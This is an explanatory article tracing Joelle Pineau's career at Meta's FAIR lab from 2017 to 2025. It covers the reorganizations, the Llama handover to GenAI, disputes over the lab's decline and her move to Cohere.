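# Joelle Pineau's rise from head of FAIR Montreal to leader of Meta's AI research lab

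## From the Montreal lab to co-managing director, 2017 to 2022

Joelle Pineau is a Canadian computer scientist who led FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, until May 2025. Meta was called Facebook until 2021, and FAIR first stood for Facebook AI Research. The company later changed the name to Fundamental AI Research. Pineau joined FAIR in 2017 to open its Montreal branch. By about 2020 she was running the whole lab with a colleague, and from 2023 she ran it alone.

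Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, set up the lab in December 2013. Its director was Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had developed the convolutional neural network, a design that became standard in image recognition. LeCun stayed on part-time at the university. His announcement, reprinted in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), set a "long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence." In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Pineau recalled that Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, to persuade researchers to join.

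FAIR had no product to ship. Its researchers chose their own questions and practised open science, publishing their papers, code and models for outsiders to use and check. A separate group, Applied Machine Learning, put AI into Facebook's products, including the News Feed. Some of FAIR's work still reached those products. A handful of its researchers started PyTorch, a free software toolkit for building neural networks, which nobody had commissioned. By the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook was running it in products that billions of people used.

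Pineau was born in Ottawa, studied engineering at the University of Waterloo and finished a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. Her subject was planning under uncertainty, or how a machine should act when it cannot be sure what state the world is in. A robot that helps an elderly person around the house has this problem because its sensors are noisy and it cannot see what the person wants. In the usual mathematical model, the robot keeps a probability for every possible state of the world and chooses its actions based on those probabilities. There are infinitely many such sets of probabilities, and working out the best action for all of them soon becomes impractical. Pineau's best-known early algorithm, point-based value iteration, works out good actions for a sample of them and applies the results to the rest. She then became a professor at McGill University in Montreal,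 where she co-directed the Reasoning and Learning Lab and worked on a robotic wheelchair, medical treatment and programs that converse.

### The Montreal lab

Facebook opened FAIR Montreal on 15 September 2017 at a McGill ceremony attended by Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. Google and Microsoft already had AI labs in the city. In *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal*, LeCun named Pineau head of the lab and promised a wide range of research with a special focus on reinforcement learning and dialogue systems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Dialogue systems are programs that hold a conversation.

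Both were Pineau's fields. They also suited the company, since a program that combined them could make a far better chatbot or digital assistant than those of the day, as Vanian (2017) pointed out in *Facebook’s Artificial Intelligence Is Spreading to This City*. But when an interviewer asked which products might use her lab's research, Pineau (2017) answered in *A conversation with Dr. Joëlle Pineau* that she was still exploring the Facebook organization, and went on to the research problem of getting a bot to remember earlier parts of a conversation.

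The Montreal lab opened with 10 researchers. Facebook planned to triple that number within a year, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Facebook launches artificial intelligence research lab in Montreal* (2017), or over a couple of years, according to BetaNews' *Facebook's new AI research lab opens in Montreal*. LeCun told Vanian that about 105 researchers and engineers worked at FAIR's three older sites, in Menlo Park, New York and Paris, split roughly equally. With 30 researchers, Montreal would have been nearly as large as each of those sites, which had about 35 people apiece. When the lab opened, Pineau led fewer than one in ten of FAIR's people.

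Facebook also pledged $7 million to McGill, Université de Montréal, the Montreal machine learning institute Mila, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports groups of researchers across universities. Accounts differ on whether these were US or Canadian dollars. Mila announced more than 7 million US dollars, while the news agency AFP reported 7 million Canadian dollars in *Facebook opens AI lab in Canada, with Trudeau on hand* (2017). The Canadian figure is probably right, because BetaNews and the investment agency Montréal International both put the pledge at $5.75 million, almost exactly what 7 million Canadian dollars was worth in US dollars that September. CIFAR's share was 2.625 million US dollars over five years, according to Computer Graphics World's *Facebook Announces Major AI Commitment to CIFAR* (2017). The company had its own interest in supporting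 these institutions, as Pineau said plainly that FAIR had come to Montreal to be near the students as they graduated.

Pineau kept her McGill post and expected to spend half her time in academia. Facebook (2018) described such double appointments as common at FAIR and gave hers as one of several examples. Pascal Vincent, a Université de Montréal professor who joined the new lab with her, and LeCun had the same arrangement.

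It is harder to say how she got the job, since Facebook does not seem to have described any search. Pineau has said that she had read the work of FAIR's researchers for years, liked the lab's openness, and did not want to leave Montreal. Her talks with the company became "much more real", she said, once it took an interest in a lab there, so the plans to open the lab and to hire her probably developed together. LeCun would have known of her in any case, because she was a senior fellow in Learning in Machines & Brains, a CIFAR programme that he directed jointly with Yoshua Bengio, the head of Mila. Nobody has said, though, that the programme got her the post.

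### The handover of January 2018

Four months after the Montreal opening, LeCun gave up running FAIR. Until then, FAIR under LeCun and Applied Machine Learning under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had reported separately to Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer. LeCun told Quartz that so many of the company's systems now ran on deep learning that Schroepfer no longer had time to manage both groups, and that somebody had to oversee research, development and the link to products together.

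Facebook gave that job to an outsider, Jérôme Pesenti, who had been chief technology officer of IBM's big data group and then chief executive of an AI start-up. He took over both groups and reported to Schroepfer, while LeCun and Quiñonero Candela now reported to him. The Applied Machine Learning engineers who worked on the speed of the underlying systems moved to Facebook's general infrastructure division, and those who stayed were to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects. These changes led to the company's central AI organization, which included both the research lab and the applied teams until June 2022.

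LeCun took the new title of Chief AI Scientist and kept control of FAIR's research direction, according to both Quartz and Business Insider's *Facebook gets a new AI boss as it reorganizes*. Pesenti took over day-to-day operations and the management of more than a hundred researchers, which LeCun was happy to hand over. LeCun had also taken part in the search for Pesenti, so it is hard to read the change as a forced demotion, though it did leave him one step further from Zuckerberg.

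Pineau's formal role did not change, and she still headed one site. But the handover had split LeCun's old job in two. He continued to set the direction of research, while an executive who was also responsible for product work and software systems took over running the lab. That executive would eventually want someone to run FAIR for him, a job Pineau later came to share.

In July 2018 Pineau was still one of several site heads at FAIR. That month Facebook announced a new lab in Pittsburgh under Jessica Hodgins, a robotics and computer graphics professor at Carnegie Mellon, and put Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher from Berkeley, in charge of FAIR in Menlo Park. Vanian (2018) reports in *Facebook’s Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* that LeCun put all of FAIR at about 170 people that month.

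### The reproducibility programme

Pineau's best-documented work of these years was outside the company. For the 2019 NeurIPS conference, she and Koustuv Sinha, a McGill doctoral student, held two new posts on the organizing committee responsible for reproducibility, meaning whether a second team gets similar results from the same data and code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme with three parts. The first was a policy that expected, but did not require, accepted papers with a new algorithm to have their code submitted by the final deadline. The share of papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 75%. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% the same year under its own policy, so the rise was not unique to NeurIPS. The second was a challenge in which outside teams, many of them university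 classes, picked accepted papers and tried to reproduce the results. They claimed 173 papers, up from 90 in the previous round, and 84 of their reports were reviewed. The third was a checklist that every author had to fill in, covering points such as how they ran the experiments and whether they gave error bars. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. For many items, papers that answered "yes" had a higher acceptance rate, but their topics or the reviewers' expectations might explain that, and Pineau and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme made papers better.

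Pesenti shared her interest in reproducibility. In *Facebook as an AI company*, an interview with Turck from about the middle of 2020, he named LeCun and Pineau as colleagues who were passionate about it, and he counted work with conferences on the checklist among the company's own efforts. He evidently thought well of Pineau, but nobody involved seems to have claimed that the programme helped her get promoted.

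### Co-managing director

Around 2020 Pineau and Antoine Bordes became co-managing directors of FAIR, jointly running the lab across all its sites. There seems to be no dated announcement of the appointment, so the year is inferred, mostly from the dates of Bordes's career. According to AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes*, a conference biography, he spent nine years building up FAIR, the last three as co-managing director. The Org's *Antoine Bordes*, a business directory entry, lists him at his next employer, the defence company Helsing, from March 2023, which would put the start of those three years in early 2020. Biographies round their numbers, so the true date could easily be six months earlier or later.

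The evidence about Pineau is consistent with this but doesn't narrow it much. OpenUM's *Joelle Pineau*, an undated biography, gives her the title and lists a prize she won in May 2019, so it must be later than that. The earliest dated mention seems to be from January 2021, when Facebook introduced her in an interview as a McGill professor who "also co-leads" the lab. Undated biographies are poor evidence because they can keep outdated titles. Meta's *Joelle Pineau*, her staff page, still has "co-managing director" in the heading, but the text underneath calls her a vice president, and the page lists a publication from March 2024, a year after Bordes had gone to Helsing.

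No one at Facebook appears to have explained publicly why Pineau and Bordes were chosen. Bordes had come to FAIR in 2014 from the CNRS, the French national research agency, after a postdoctoral stay in Bengio's lab in Montreal, and he worked on getting machines to understand language. Like Pineau, he was an academic researcher who already worked in the lab, whereas Pesenti had come from outside the company with experience of running products. Pesenti ran FAIR day to day, so the appointment was probably his to make. LeCun directed the research and may well have had a say, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether Pineau and Bordes split the work by site, by field or not at all.

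The step up was still large. Pineau had started with 10 researchers in one office. When Turck suggested to Pesenti that FAIR had 300 researchers in eight offices, Pesenti declined to give a figure but said this was in the right range.

Her authority did not extend beyond the lab, however. FAIR reported to Pesenti, who reported to Schroepfer, who reported to Zuckerberg. Pesenti said his organization worked on AI for products, software systems such as PyTorch, and research. FAIR did only part of that research, alongside an applied research team. Facebook's product teams had more machine learning engineers than Pesenti's whole organization. The co-managing directors therefore ran the company's fundamental research but did not manage the far larger number of people who put AI in front of users. Even inside the lab, they worked alongside LeCun, who had kept control of the research direction in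 2018 and was, by Pesenti's account, still very involved.

Pineau and Bordes worked under this arrangement until June 2022, when Meta broke up the central AI organization and Pesenti left.

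## The June 2022 reorganization of Meta's AI teams

On 2 June 2022 Meta announced that it was breaking up its central AI organization and moving most of its work to the groups that build the company's products. The announcement was a short post by Andrew Bosworth, *Building with AI across all of Meta* (Meta, 2022). Bosworth had recently succeeded Mike Schroepfer as chief technology officer. Two of the old organization's teams, FAIR and a smaller applied group, moved to Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division that Bosworth also ran.

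### The reason for the change

Bosworth credited the plan to Jérôme Pesenti, who had run the central AI organization since 2018. Bosworth wrote that Pesenti had concluded that central control gave the company "leverage in some areas" but made it hard to integrate AI into products as deeply as it wanted.

A central group might develop a better way to choose which advertisement to show, but the engineers who ran the advertising system still had to fit it into their software. Bosworth called this step the last mile and wrote that it could prove "too far for downstream teams to close the gap". Irina Kofman, a senior director who had worked in the central organization, described the same problem that October in Meta's *How new AI chief Irina Kofman is weaving artificial intelligence into everything* (2022). When the applied researchers offered the Ads team a new technique, for example, the results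 were sometimes great, she said, and at other times the work was "a lot more challenging".

The applied AI teams moved into the product groups, which now owned the AI systems they used. Bosworth used the name AI Innovation Centers for the teams responsible for bringing new AI into each area. His one condition was that the product groups invest in advancing the state of the art as well as in supporting existing systems. The condition made sense, because a product group with targets to meet could easily spend everything on the systems it already had. But Bosworth set no minimum budget or headcount for the longer-term work, and the only check he named was a new leadership team under Pineau.

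Central control had also had advantages, as the move to PyTorch shows. When Pesenti arrived, Facebook was supporting both PyTorch and a second toolkit, Caffe2, with a third piece of software to connect them. In Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*, a podcast interview from December 2022, he recalled calling this "a non-decision" and telling the team to pick one. The team chose PyTorch, and over the next four years the company moved almost everything to it. A dozen product groups, each with its own AI engineers, would have found it much harder to agree on one toolkit.

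*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes similar moves at Microsoft and Google to bring AI closer to products, and cites a Wall Street Journal figure that 37% of large AI companies had a central AI group in 2019. It argues that a central team helps while a technology is new, because it can set standards and build shared tools, and that business units can manage on their own once they have experienced developers. That argument fits advertising and recommendations, where Meta had used machine learning for years, but it fits generative AI much less well, since that was still new in 2022. In February 2023, eight months after the reorganization, Zuckerberg set up a single generative AI group under Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*, also in The Batch.

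### Where the teams went

Until June 2022, the four teams below all belonged to the central AI organization under Pesenti. The moves are the ones Bosworth listed, and the descriptions draw partly on *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*.

| Team | Its work | New home |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Reducing bias and related harms in the company's AI systems | Social Impact, which makes tools for nonprofits that use Meta's platforms |
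| AI for Product | Recommendations, advertising, commerce and the protection of users | Product engineering |
| AI4AR | AI for augmented and virtual reality | The XR ("extended reality") team in Reality Labs |
| FAIR | Fundamental research | Reality Labs Research |

Bosworth also praised a team called AI Platform but left it out of his list of moves. It may have gone to the company's infrastructure engineers, since Kofman later listed infrastructure among the areas the AI Innovation Centers covered.

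FAIR was a small part of the organization Pesenti had managed, which he told Weights & Biases had "a few thousand people" by the time he left. FAIR had about 300 researchers in 2020, so even if it had grown a good deal since then, most of his staff went to managers other than Pineau.

Moving Responsible AI to Social Impact was odd, because Social Impact did not build the recommendation and advertising systems whose harms the team was trying to reduce. In November 2023, Reuters (2023) reported that Meta was dispersing the team, with most of those left joining generative AI and some going to AI infrastructure. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reported that the team had already lost some members to layoffs that year. Meta said that they would continue to work on preventing harms and that it wanted them closer to its core products, much the same argument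 that Bosworth had made in 2022. Only weeks before the Reuters report, Meta (2023) had said in its response to the UK AI Safety Summit that it continued to invest in the team. Meta had cut a separate team, Responsible Innovation, in September 2022, as Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*.

### Pesenti's departure

Pesenti left in mid-June, after helping with the first weeks of the change. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* reported on the day of the announcement that he had helped design the new structure. The plan left him no obvious job because it distributed nearly everything he ran.

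Pesenti's later interviews suggest that he was ready to leave. He told Weights & Biases that he had been a manager for about ten years, was enjoying writing code again, and found it "kind of disappointing" that advertising had been the most successful application of AI so far. By 2023 he had founded Sizzle, a company that makes an AI tutor. *Meta's top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech* (Fore and Suarez, 2023) traces the change to his wish, formed partly during the pandemic, to do work with a clearer benefit to people. All of this comes from Pesenti or Meta, and neither had much reason to publicize a disagreement if there was one. Still, the accounts are consistent, and nobody seems to have reported that Meta pushed him out.

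### What Pineau gained

Bosworth mentioned Pineau twice, first naming her, Antoine Bordes and Yann LeCun as the people who would continue to lead FAIR. Pineau and Bordes were already its co-managing directors, and LeCun already directed its research. The Decoder, in *Meta repositions itself in AI, making it the heart of the business*, took Bosworth's sentence to mean that LeCun led the lab and managed it with the other two. Bosworth had put Pineau's name first, but he did not rank the three or explain how they divided the work.

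The second mention concerned a new role. Meta would form a "cross-functional AI leadership team led by Joelle", with members from different parts of the company, to evaluate progress in AI across all of Meta. Pineau's authority had previously been limited to FAIR. Now she had a formal part in judging work that belonged to other executives. Bosworth had chosen her over both Bordes and LeCun, and he gave no reason. The choice is perhaps the first public sign that Meta's leadership saw her as more than a co-leader.

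Pineau could tell the company that a product group was neglecting longer-term AI work, but nothing in the announcement let her move the group's engineers or change its budget. Bosworth had just given the product groups ownership of the AI systems, so the people who ran those systems presumably still reported to managers there. Some press coverage made her role sound bigger. Axios wrote that the AI leads on the new team would "report to" Pineau, and The Decoder wrote that the team would manage development as well as assess it, but Bosworth claimed neither.

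Pineau did not succeed Pesenti, whose post disappeared along with the organization. Bosworth did not mention a vice presidency for her, whereas five weeks later Meta's *Boz to the Future Episode 11* (2022), which introduced an episode of Bosworth's podcast, gave LeCun's title as "VP and Chief Scientist of AI". The reorganization also did not make her sole head of FAIR, a position she took only in early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's AI research chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*.

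The reorganization does not seem to have moved Pineau closer to Zuckerberg in the reporting line. In her 2025 farewell post, which TipRanks reprinted, she thanked four managers: Schroepfer, Pesenti, Michael Abrash and Cox. Abrash was the chief scientist of Reality Labs and led its research arm, so she probably reported to him after Pesenti left. Abrash worked under Bosworth, who reported to Zuckerberg. That would have left two executives between her and Zuckerberg, the same number as under Pesenti.

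The new leadership team's work is hard to establish because there seems to be no published evaluation, list of members or record of a decision. The best clue is the October 2022 interview with Kofman, whom Meta introduced as its "new AI chief". She led a company-wide AI function called XAI, which brought together the leaders of five AI Innovation Centers covering products, research, infrastructure, integrity and responsibility. She said its purpose was to drive overall objectives for AI at Meta. She also said her post was new and that the company no longer had "one org with a single leader making decisions".

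XAI closely resembles the team that Bosworth had promised Pineau. Both brought together AI leaders from across the company to make up for the loss of a central organization. If they were the same team, Kofman may have run it day to day for Pineau or taken it over from her. Running it for Pineau would have resembled Kofman's earlier job, described in Meta's *Irina Kofman*, leading operations and special programs for the central organization. There may instead have been two bodies, with Pineau's judging progress and Kofman's setting goals. Kofman did not mention Pineau in the interview, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

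On any of these readings, Pineau was not the only person coordinating AI across Meta by the autumn of 2022, and she may no longer have been doing it at all. XAI may not have lasted long. Kofman's last job at Meta was in product management for generative AI, according to MediaPost's *Irina Kofman Joins OpenAI As A Top Tech Officer*.

### FAIR inside Reality Labs

Reality Labs had good uses for AI research. Its headsets relied on image recognition to locate themselves in a room and track the wearer's hands. Pesenti told Weights & Biases that smart glasses were harder still, because they have no keyboard and must infer what the wearer wants from speech, gestures and surroundings. But much of FAIR's research had no special connection to headsets or glasses. For example, the lab was training language models on hundreds of millions of proteins to predict what each one does.

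Bosworth said that FAIR's "mission and charter will remain unchanged" and described that mission as achieving fundamental breakthroughs through excellent research, open science and broad collaboration. The Decoder reported, however, that the lab took a new name at this point, Fundamental AI Research.

FAIR's charter did not guarantee its funding, and the reorganization separated the lab from the teams in the central AI organization that improved advertising and recommendations. Pesenti said that the returns on those teams' work justified his whole budget several times over. FAIR now belonged to Reality Labs, which lost $10.2 billion in 2021 and $13.7 billion in 2022, as Fortune (2023) reported. Zuckerberg was willing to bear those losses, and there is no clear evidence that they reduced FAIR's staff or computing power. But the new division had to justify its own spending, and FAIR could no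 longer point to advertising gains made by teams in the same organization.

The sharpest criticism of the move came almost three years later, when *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) called it a "seeming demotion" and said it prompted many FAIR researchers to leave. Goldman had spoken to seven former Meta employees, several of them from FAIR. The claim may well have come from them, but she did not attribute it to any of them or say how many people left because of the move.

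Researchers had been leaving before June 2022. On 2 April, Roy (2022) wrote about departures in *Meta's A.I. exodus*. Baystreet's *Meta AI Department Thins Out* named four people who had left since December 2021, including Edward Grefenstette, who had led work on reinforcement learning, and Douwe Kiela, who went to the start-up Hugging Face. The move to Reality Labs cannot explain those departures, although Meta's wider turn towards virtual reality might have contributed.

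Meta lost many AI researchers over the following year, for several possible reasons. In June 2023 Business Insider's *Meta lost a third of its AI researchers over the last year* (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that at least a third of Meta's researchers with published AI work had gone, many of them because of burnout or a lack of faith in the company. Meta had laid off more than 11,000 people in November 2022, and more researchers left after OpenAI released ChatGPT that month. *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*, which draws on the same Journal report, adds that people working on large language models had struggled to get computing power and engineering help. It also reports that eight of the 19 researchers who wrote the paper on OPT, a language model Meta released in 2022, had resigned or lost their jobs. Neither account cites the move to Reality Labs as a cause. The move was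 probably one reason among several, since a researcher who thought the company was betting on the wrong technology could easily have seen it as confirmation, but nobody has shown that it was the main one.

Meta does not appear to have answered this criticism. Bosworth gave his assurance about the mission on the day of the announcement, before the criticism was made. When Goldman asked the company in 2025 about FAIR's decline, it replied that its commitment to the lab remained strong and did not address what had happened in 2022. FAIR had moved again in January 2024, when Meta combined it with the GenAI product group. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, described that change as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and other rivals.

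## Sole head of FAIR, 2023 to 2025

Pineau began running FAIR alone in early 2023, according to Bloomberg, at about the time Antoine Bordes resigned. Reuters and *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, give only the year. Meta does not seem to have announced the change, so Bordes's departure is the best guide to the date.

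Pineau probably became sole head of FAIR between mid-February and mid-March 2023. Bordes resigned a week before FAIR released its language model Llama in late February, according to a September 2023 report by the technology news site The Information, which McKay summarizes in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. That puts his resignation around the middle of the month. On 15 March, Helsing (2023) announced that it had hired him, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Executive Joins European Defense Startup to Develop AI* (2023) already described him as a former director.

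Accounts of why Bordes left differ. According to McKay's summary, he was overworked and burnt out from keeping California hours. Bordes told Bloomberg Law that the war in Ukraine was "a big driver". Both may be true, since Bordes was starting a new job and had little reason to mention burnout.

Pineau probably became sole head because Bordes left, although no source states this outright. The two had shared the post, Bordes resigned, and Meta does not appear to have named another co-director. If this is right, she became sole head by keeping the post she had held since about 2020 while Meta left Bordes's position unfilled, not by winning a contest for the job.

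Her title of Vice President of AI Research is harder to date. Andrew Bosworth did not use it for her in June 2022, and the earliest dated use seems to be from January 2024, when Heath called her "the VP who leads FAIR" in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*. Meta's staff page lists two titles for her. She may have held both at once, which would mean she was promoted before Bordes left, but the heading may be out of date. The best guess seems to be that she was promoted in 2023, when she took over the whole lab.

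By April 2025 the lab had about 1,000 employees, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman repeats. Goldman lists sites in Menlo Park, New York, London, Paris, Seattle, Pittsburgh, Tel Aviv and Montreal. The 2020 figure of roughly 300 counted only researchers, so some of the growth may be a difference in counting. Pineau said in University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty* that she spent about 80% of her time working for Meta in her last few years there, up from half.

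### How Llama passed to GenAI

FAIR's biggest success of 2023 came out of a dispute that began before Pineau was in sole charge. Training a large language model ties up thousands of specialized chips for weeks, so other teams have to wait. In 2022 a mostly American team at FAIR released OPT, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A team in Paris was meanwhile developing Llama, a smaller model that it believed could match larger ones. By McKay's account, the Paris team felt that it got too little computing power compared with the OPT team, and both sides took their disputes up the chain of command. Bordes, the senior FAIR manager in Paris, then resigned, which made the split worse. Meta eventually dropped OPT and assigned members of both teams to Llama 2.

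Pineau acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others. She told The Information that a group of leaders from different parts of the business allocated computing power about once a month. She presumably had a say in that group, but she could not decide alone how many chips her researchers got. She also said that she probably spent most of her time attracting and keeping good people.

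Pineau lost most of Llama's creators. Six of the 14 researchers credited on the first Llama paper had left or were leaving by mid-2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*, citing the Wall Street Journal. By September more than half had gone. Johnivan (2025), in *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, put the number of departures at 11 in May 2025. Two of those who left in 2023 co-founded Mistral AI, a French competitor, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple.

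The dispute over chips was probably one cause, but the evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because McKay and Goldman both rely on the same report in The Information. Rival companies were also making these researchers generous offers. McKay points out that everyone who wrote the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had by then left Google.

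A second change came on 27 February 2023, days after the Llama release, when Zuckerberg announced the product group that became GenAI. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported that it would start with dozens of employees from teams across the company, under Ahmad Al-Dahle, a machine learning executive who would report to Chris Cox. Some of them came from FAIR. The group soon grew to hundreds of people and drew more than 2,000 internal applications, according to The Decoder, and Meta moved computing hardware to it from research. Within weeks of taking sole charge, Pineau was competing for staff and chips with another Meta group that reported to a different executive and had Zuckerberg's public support.

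Sources disagree about which group built Llama 2, released in July 2023. Goldman credits Pineau and FAIR, and says that a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri took over the Llama work afterwards. Kahn credits GenAI. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists "GenAI, Meta" as the only affiliation, which suggests that the model was not purely FAIR's. But six of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, including its lead author, Hugo Touvron, also wrote this one, as did Moya Chen, who had worked on OPT. Most likely, FAIR researchers did an important part of the work and Meta moved them to GenAI before it was finished, in which case the handover would have happened during Llama 2's development rather than after it.

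No source names the person who decided to move Llama out of FAIR, and none attributes the decision to Pineau. The move followed fairly directly from Zuckerberg's decision to create GenAI. Pineau's name is not on either Llama paper, though she has called open access to such models her "passion project". The public still associated her with Llama long after it left FAIR. When she resigned in 2025, Bloomberg listed it among her group's projects.

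### The move under Chris Cox

In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR from Reality Labs, where it had been since 2022, to the product organization under Cox, who already oversaw GenAI. FAIR and GenAI were supposed to follow a common research plan, but they remained separate organizations, and FAIR kept its name and its own head. The arrangement seems to have been looser than the merger Kahn described or the consolidation into a single group that Goldman reported. Zuckerberg told Heath that he was bringing the company's two main research labs "adjacent" to each other. *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (Axios, 2025) reports that when Cox divided the generative AI work into a product team and a unit for Llama and related technology in May 2025, he left FAIR outside both.

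Zuckerberg made the decision. He said that he, Bosworth and Cox were discussing how to align the company's research plans when Bosworth suggested that Cox handle the coordination directly. He did not mention Pineau or LeCun taking part. Publicly, he explained the change by saying that the next generation of services required "full general intelligence", which would need advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory. Kahn also read the announcement as a recruitment pitch. Zuckerberg said that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the most sought-after in the field, and he told The Verge that the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems.

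In a note to employees that Heath obtained, Cox named Llama "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work a person can). He also promised to streamline the legal, policy and brand review of new research. FAIR's research was thus meant to contribute to a model that another group controlled.

Zuckerberg did not expect things to feel very different after the change. He said FAIR had "operated pretty independently" inside Reality Labs, and he did not think its leaders had gone to Bosworth's staff meetings. But a former FAIR leader called the move to Goldman a "blow". A research lab can benefit from a boss who pays it little attention, and FAIR lost that advantage when it joined an organization with products to ship.

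Pineau's position may have improved at the same time. She now reported to Cox, who reported to Zuckerberg. She had probably reported to Michael Abrash before, in which case she moved up a level. According to Heath, she had reported to Bosworth, which would mean her level did not change, though he may have left out a layer.

According to University Affairs, Pineau had a strategic role among Meta's top executives for her final year and a half there, which would have begun around December 2023. She said that Zuckerberg "reached out to me directly" because he wanted to turn the business towards AI and needed someone who understood the technology and could explain it in plain terms. She said her job was to build an AI strategy for the whole company, explain the risks and opportunities, and defend decisions such as keeping research open. She gave this account after leaving Meta, and the company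 does not seem to have published anything that confirms it. It is plausible, because Zuckerberg was reorganizing Meta's AI work at that time.

Her influence on open science is hard to separate from Zuckerberg's. He had his own business reasons for releasing models, as heise online's *Head of AI research leaves Meta* explains: he believed that outside developers would build on them and Meta would benefit. Pineau may have strengthened his view or merely agreed with it. There is better evidence that her lab could decide what to withhold. She told University Affairs that her organization had built a system that could imitate a person's voice from a single sample, and had kept it private because there was then no reliable way to mark synthetic speech as fake.

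### Her resignation

Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave Meta on 30 May. She wrote in her post that "it is time to create space for others to pursue the work" and that she would take some time to observe and reflect. This did not make her reason entirely clear, as heise online remarked. A few days later, she told Goldman that "the time was simply right for me personally to refocus my energy".

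She gave more specific reasons after she left. She told University Affairs that she had taken her work as far as she could after eight years, and that she wanted to concentrate on Canada as the political climate in the United States changed. She was particularly interested in what she called digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should not depend entirely on others for its computing infrastructure and data. She said this before she had decided on her next job, so she was not simply justifying her choice of employer. Her two explanations are consistent, but neither rules out frustration with Meta, since departing executives seldom criticize a company in public.

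No source reports that Pineau resigned because of Llama 4, which GenAI had built, but the timing of her announcement led to speculation. Meta released the model days later, on a weekend, and researchers criticized the release as rushed and questioned whether the company had inflated the model's test scores.

### The dispute over FAIR's decline

Her resignation prompted Goldman's article, in which one former Meta employee said FAIR was "dying a slow death". Others among the seven people Goldman interviewed complained that Meta had moved resources from open-ended research to products, and that it gave FAIR less computing power than the teams working on generative AI. One researcher, who left in 2021, remembered a lab where "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it". Another, who left in 2023, thought Zuckerberg clearly valued GenAI more than FAIR.

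Pineau disagreed, saying there was still strong support at Meta for exploratory research and FAIR as a distinct organization. LeCun wrote that "this is most definitely not the death of FAIR" and called it a new beginning, because GenAI's existence let the lab return to long-term research. Meta said its commitment remained strong and the two groups worked closely together, but declined to comment on how it allocated computing power.

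Some former employees thought the change was natural or even welcome. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019 and later founded Lightning AI, called the earlier period a "honeymoon" and the return to products a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, argued that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money without conditions, while their own labs should work closely with product teams. "I think it is great if FAIR disappears", he said. A former FAIR researcher expected the lab to survive, because companies would need new ideas again once they had exploited the current ones.

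Goldman's critics had all left the company, and at least two of them had gone before the 2024 move and knew its effects only at second hand. Pineau, LeCun and Meta all had an interest in reassuring staff and possible recruits. Still, the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what they meant. LeCun, in his defence, took for granted that generative AI products now belonged to another group, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2023 that hardware was moving from research to GenAI. FAIR had lost its most important project and much of its claim on the company's chips. But it still had about 1,000 people, and LeCun had set it up in 2013 as a lab with no product to ship. The former employees had the stronger case on resources. It is much harder to say whether the remaining research had become worse, and neither side gave Goldman much evidence about it.

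### After Pineau

LeCun led FAIR for less than two months while Meta looked outside the company for a successor to Pineau. Before her last day, Meta had brought back Robert Fergus, who had helped start the lab with LeCun and then spent five years at Google DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. A month after she left, Zuckerberg moved FAIR into a new superintelligence division along with the product and Llama teams. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), he assigned the next generation of models to a new lab in that division rather than to FAIR.

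Pineau joined Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments, as chief AI officer in August 2025. *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported the appointment on 14 August. Cohere announced it alongside a $500 million funding round, according to PSP Investments' *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation*. She still held the post in 2026, when she received an honorary doctorate from the University of Ottawa, and remained a professor at McGill.

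## How Pineau and Yann LeCun divided the work

While Pineau managed FAIR, its founder, Yann LeCun, was Chief AI Scientist. He concentrated on long-term research and argued for his ideas in public. He had wanted a similar arrangement since 2018, when he gave up running the lab.

In January 2026, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he "kind of hated being a director". He said he had run FAIR for four or five years but was no good at managing people's careers. *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*, a news report on the interview, also quotes him saying, "I can do management, but I don't like doing it." By his account, his job for his last seven years at Meta was to advance the science, inspire other people to work on interesting things and contribute to that work himself.

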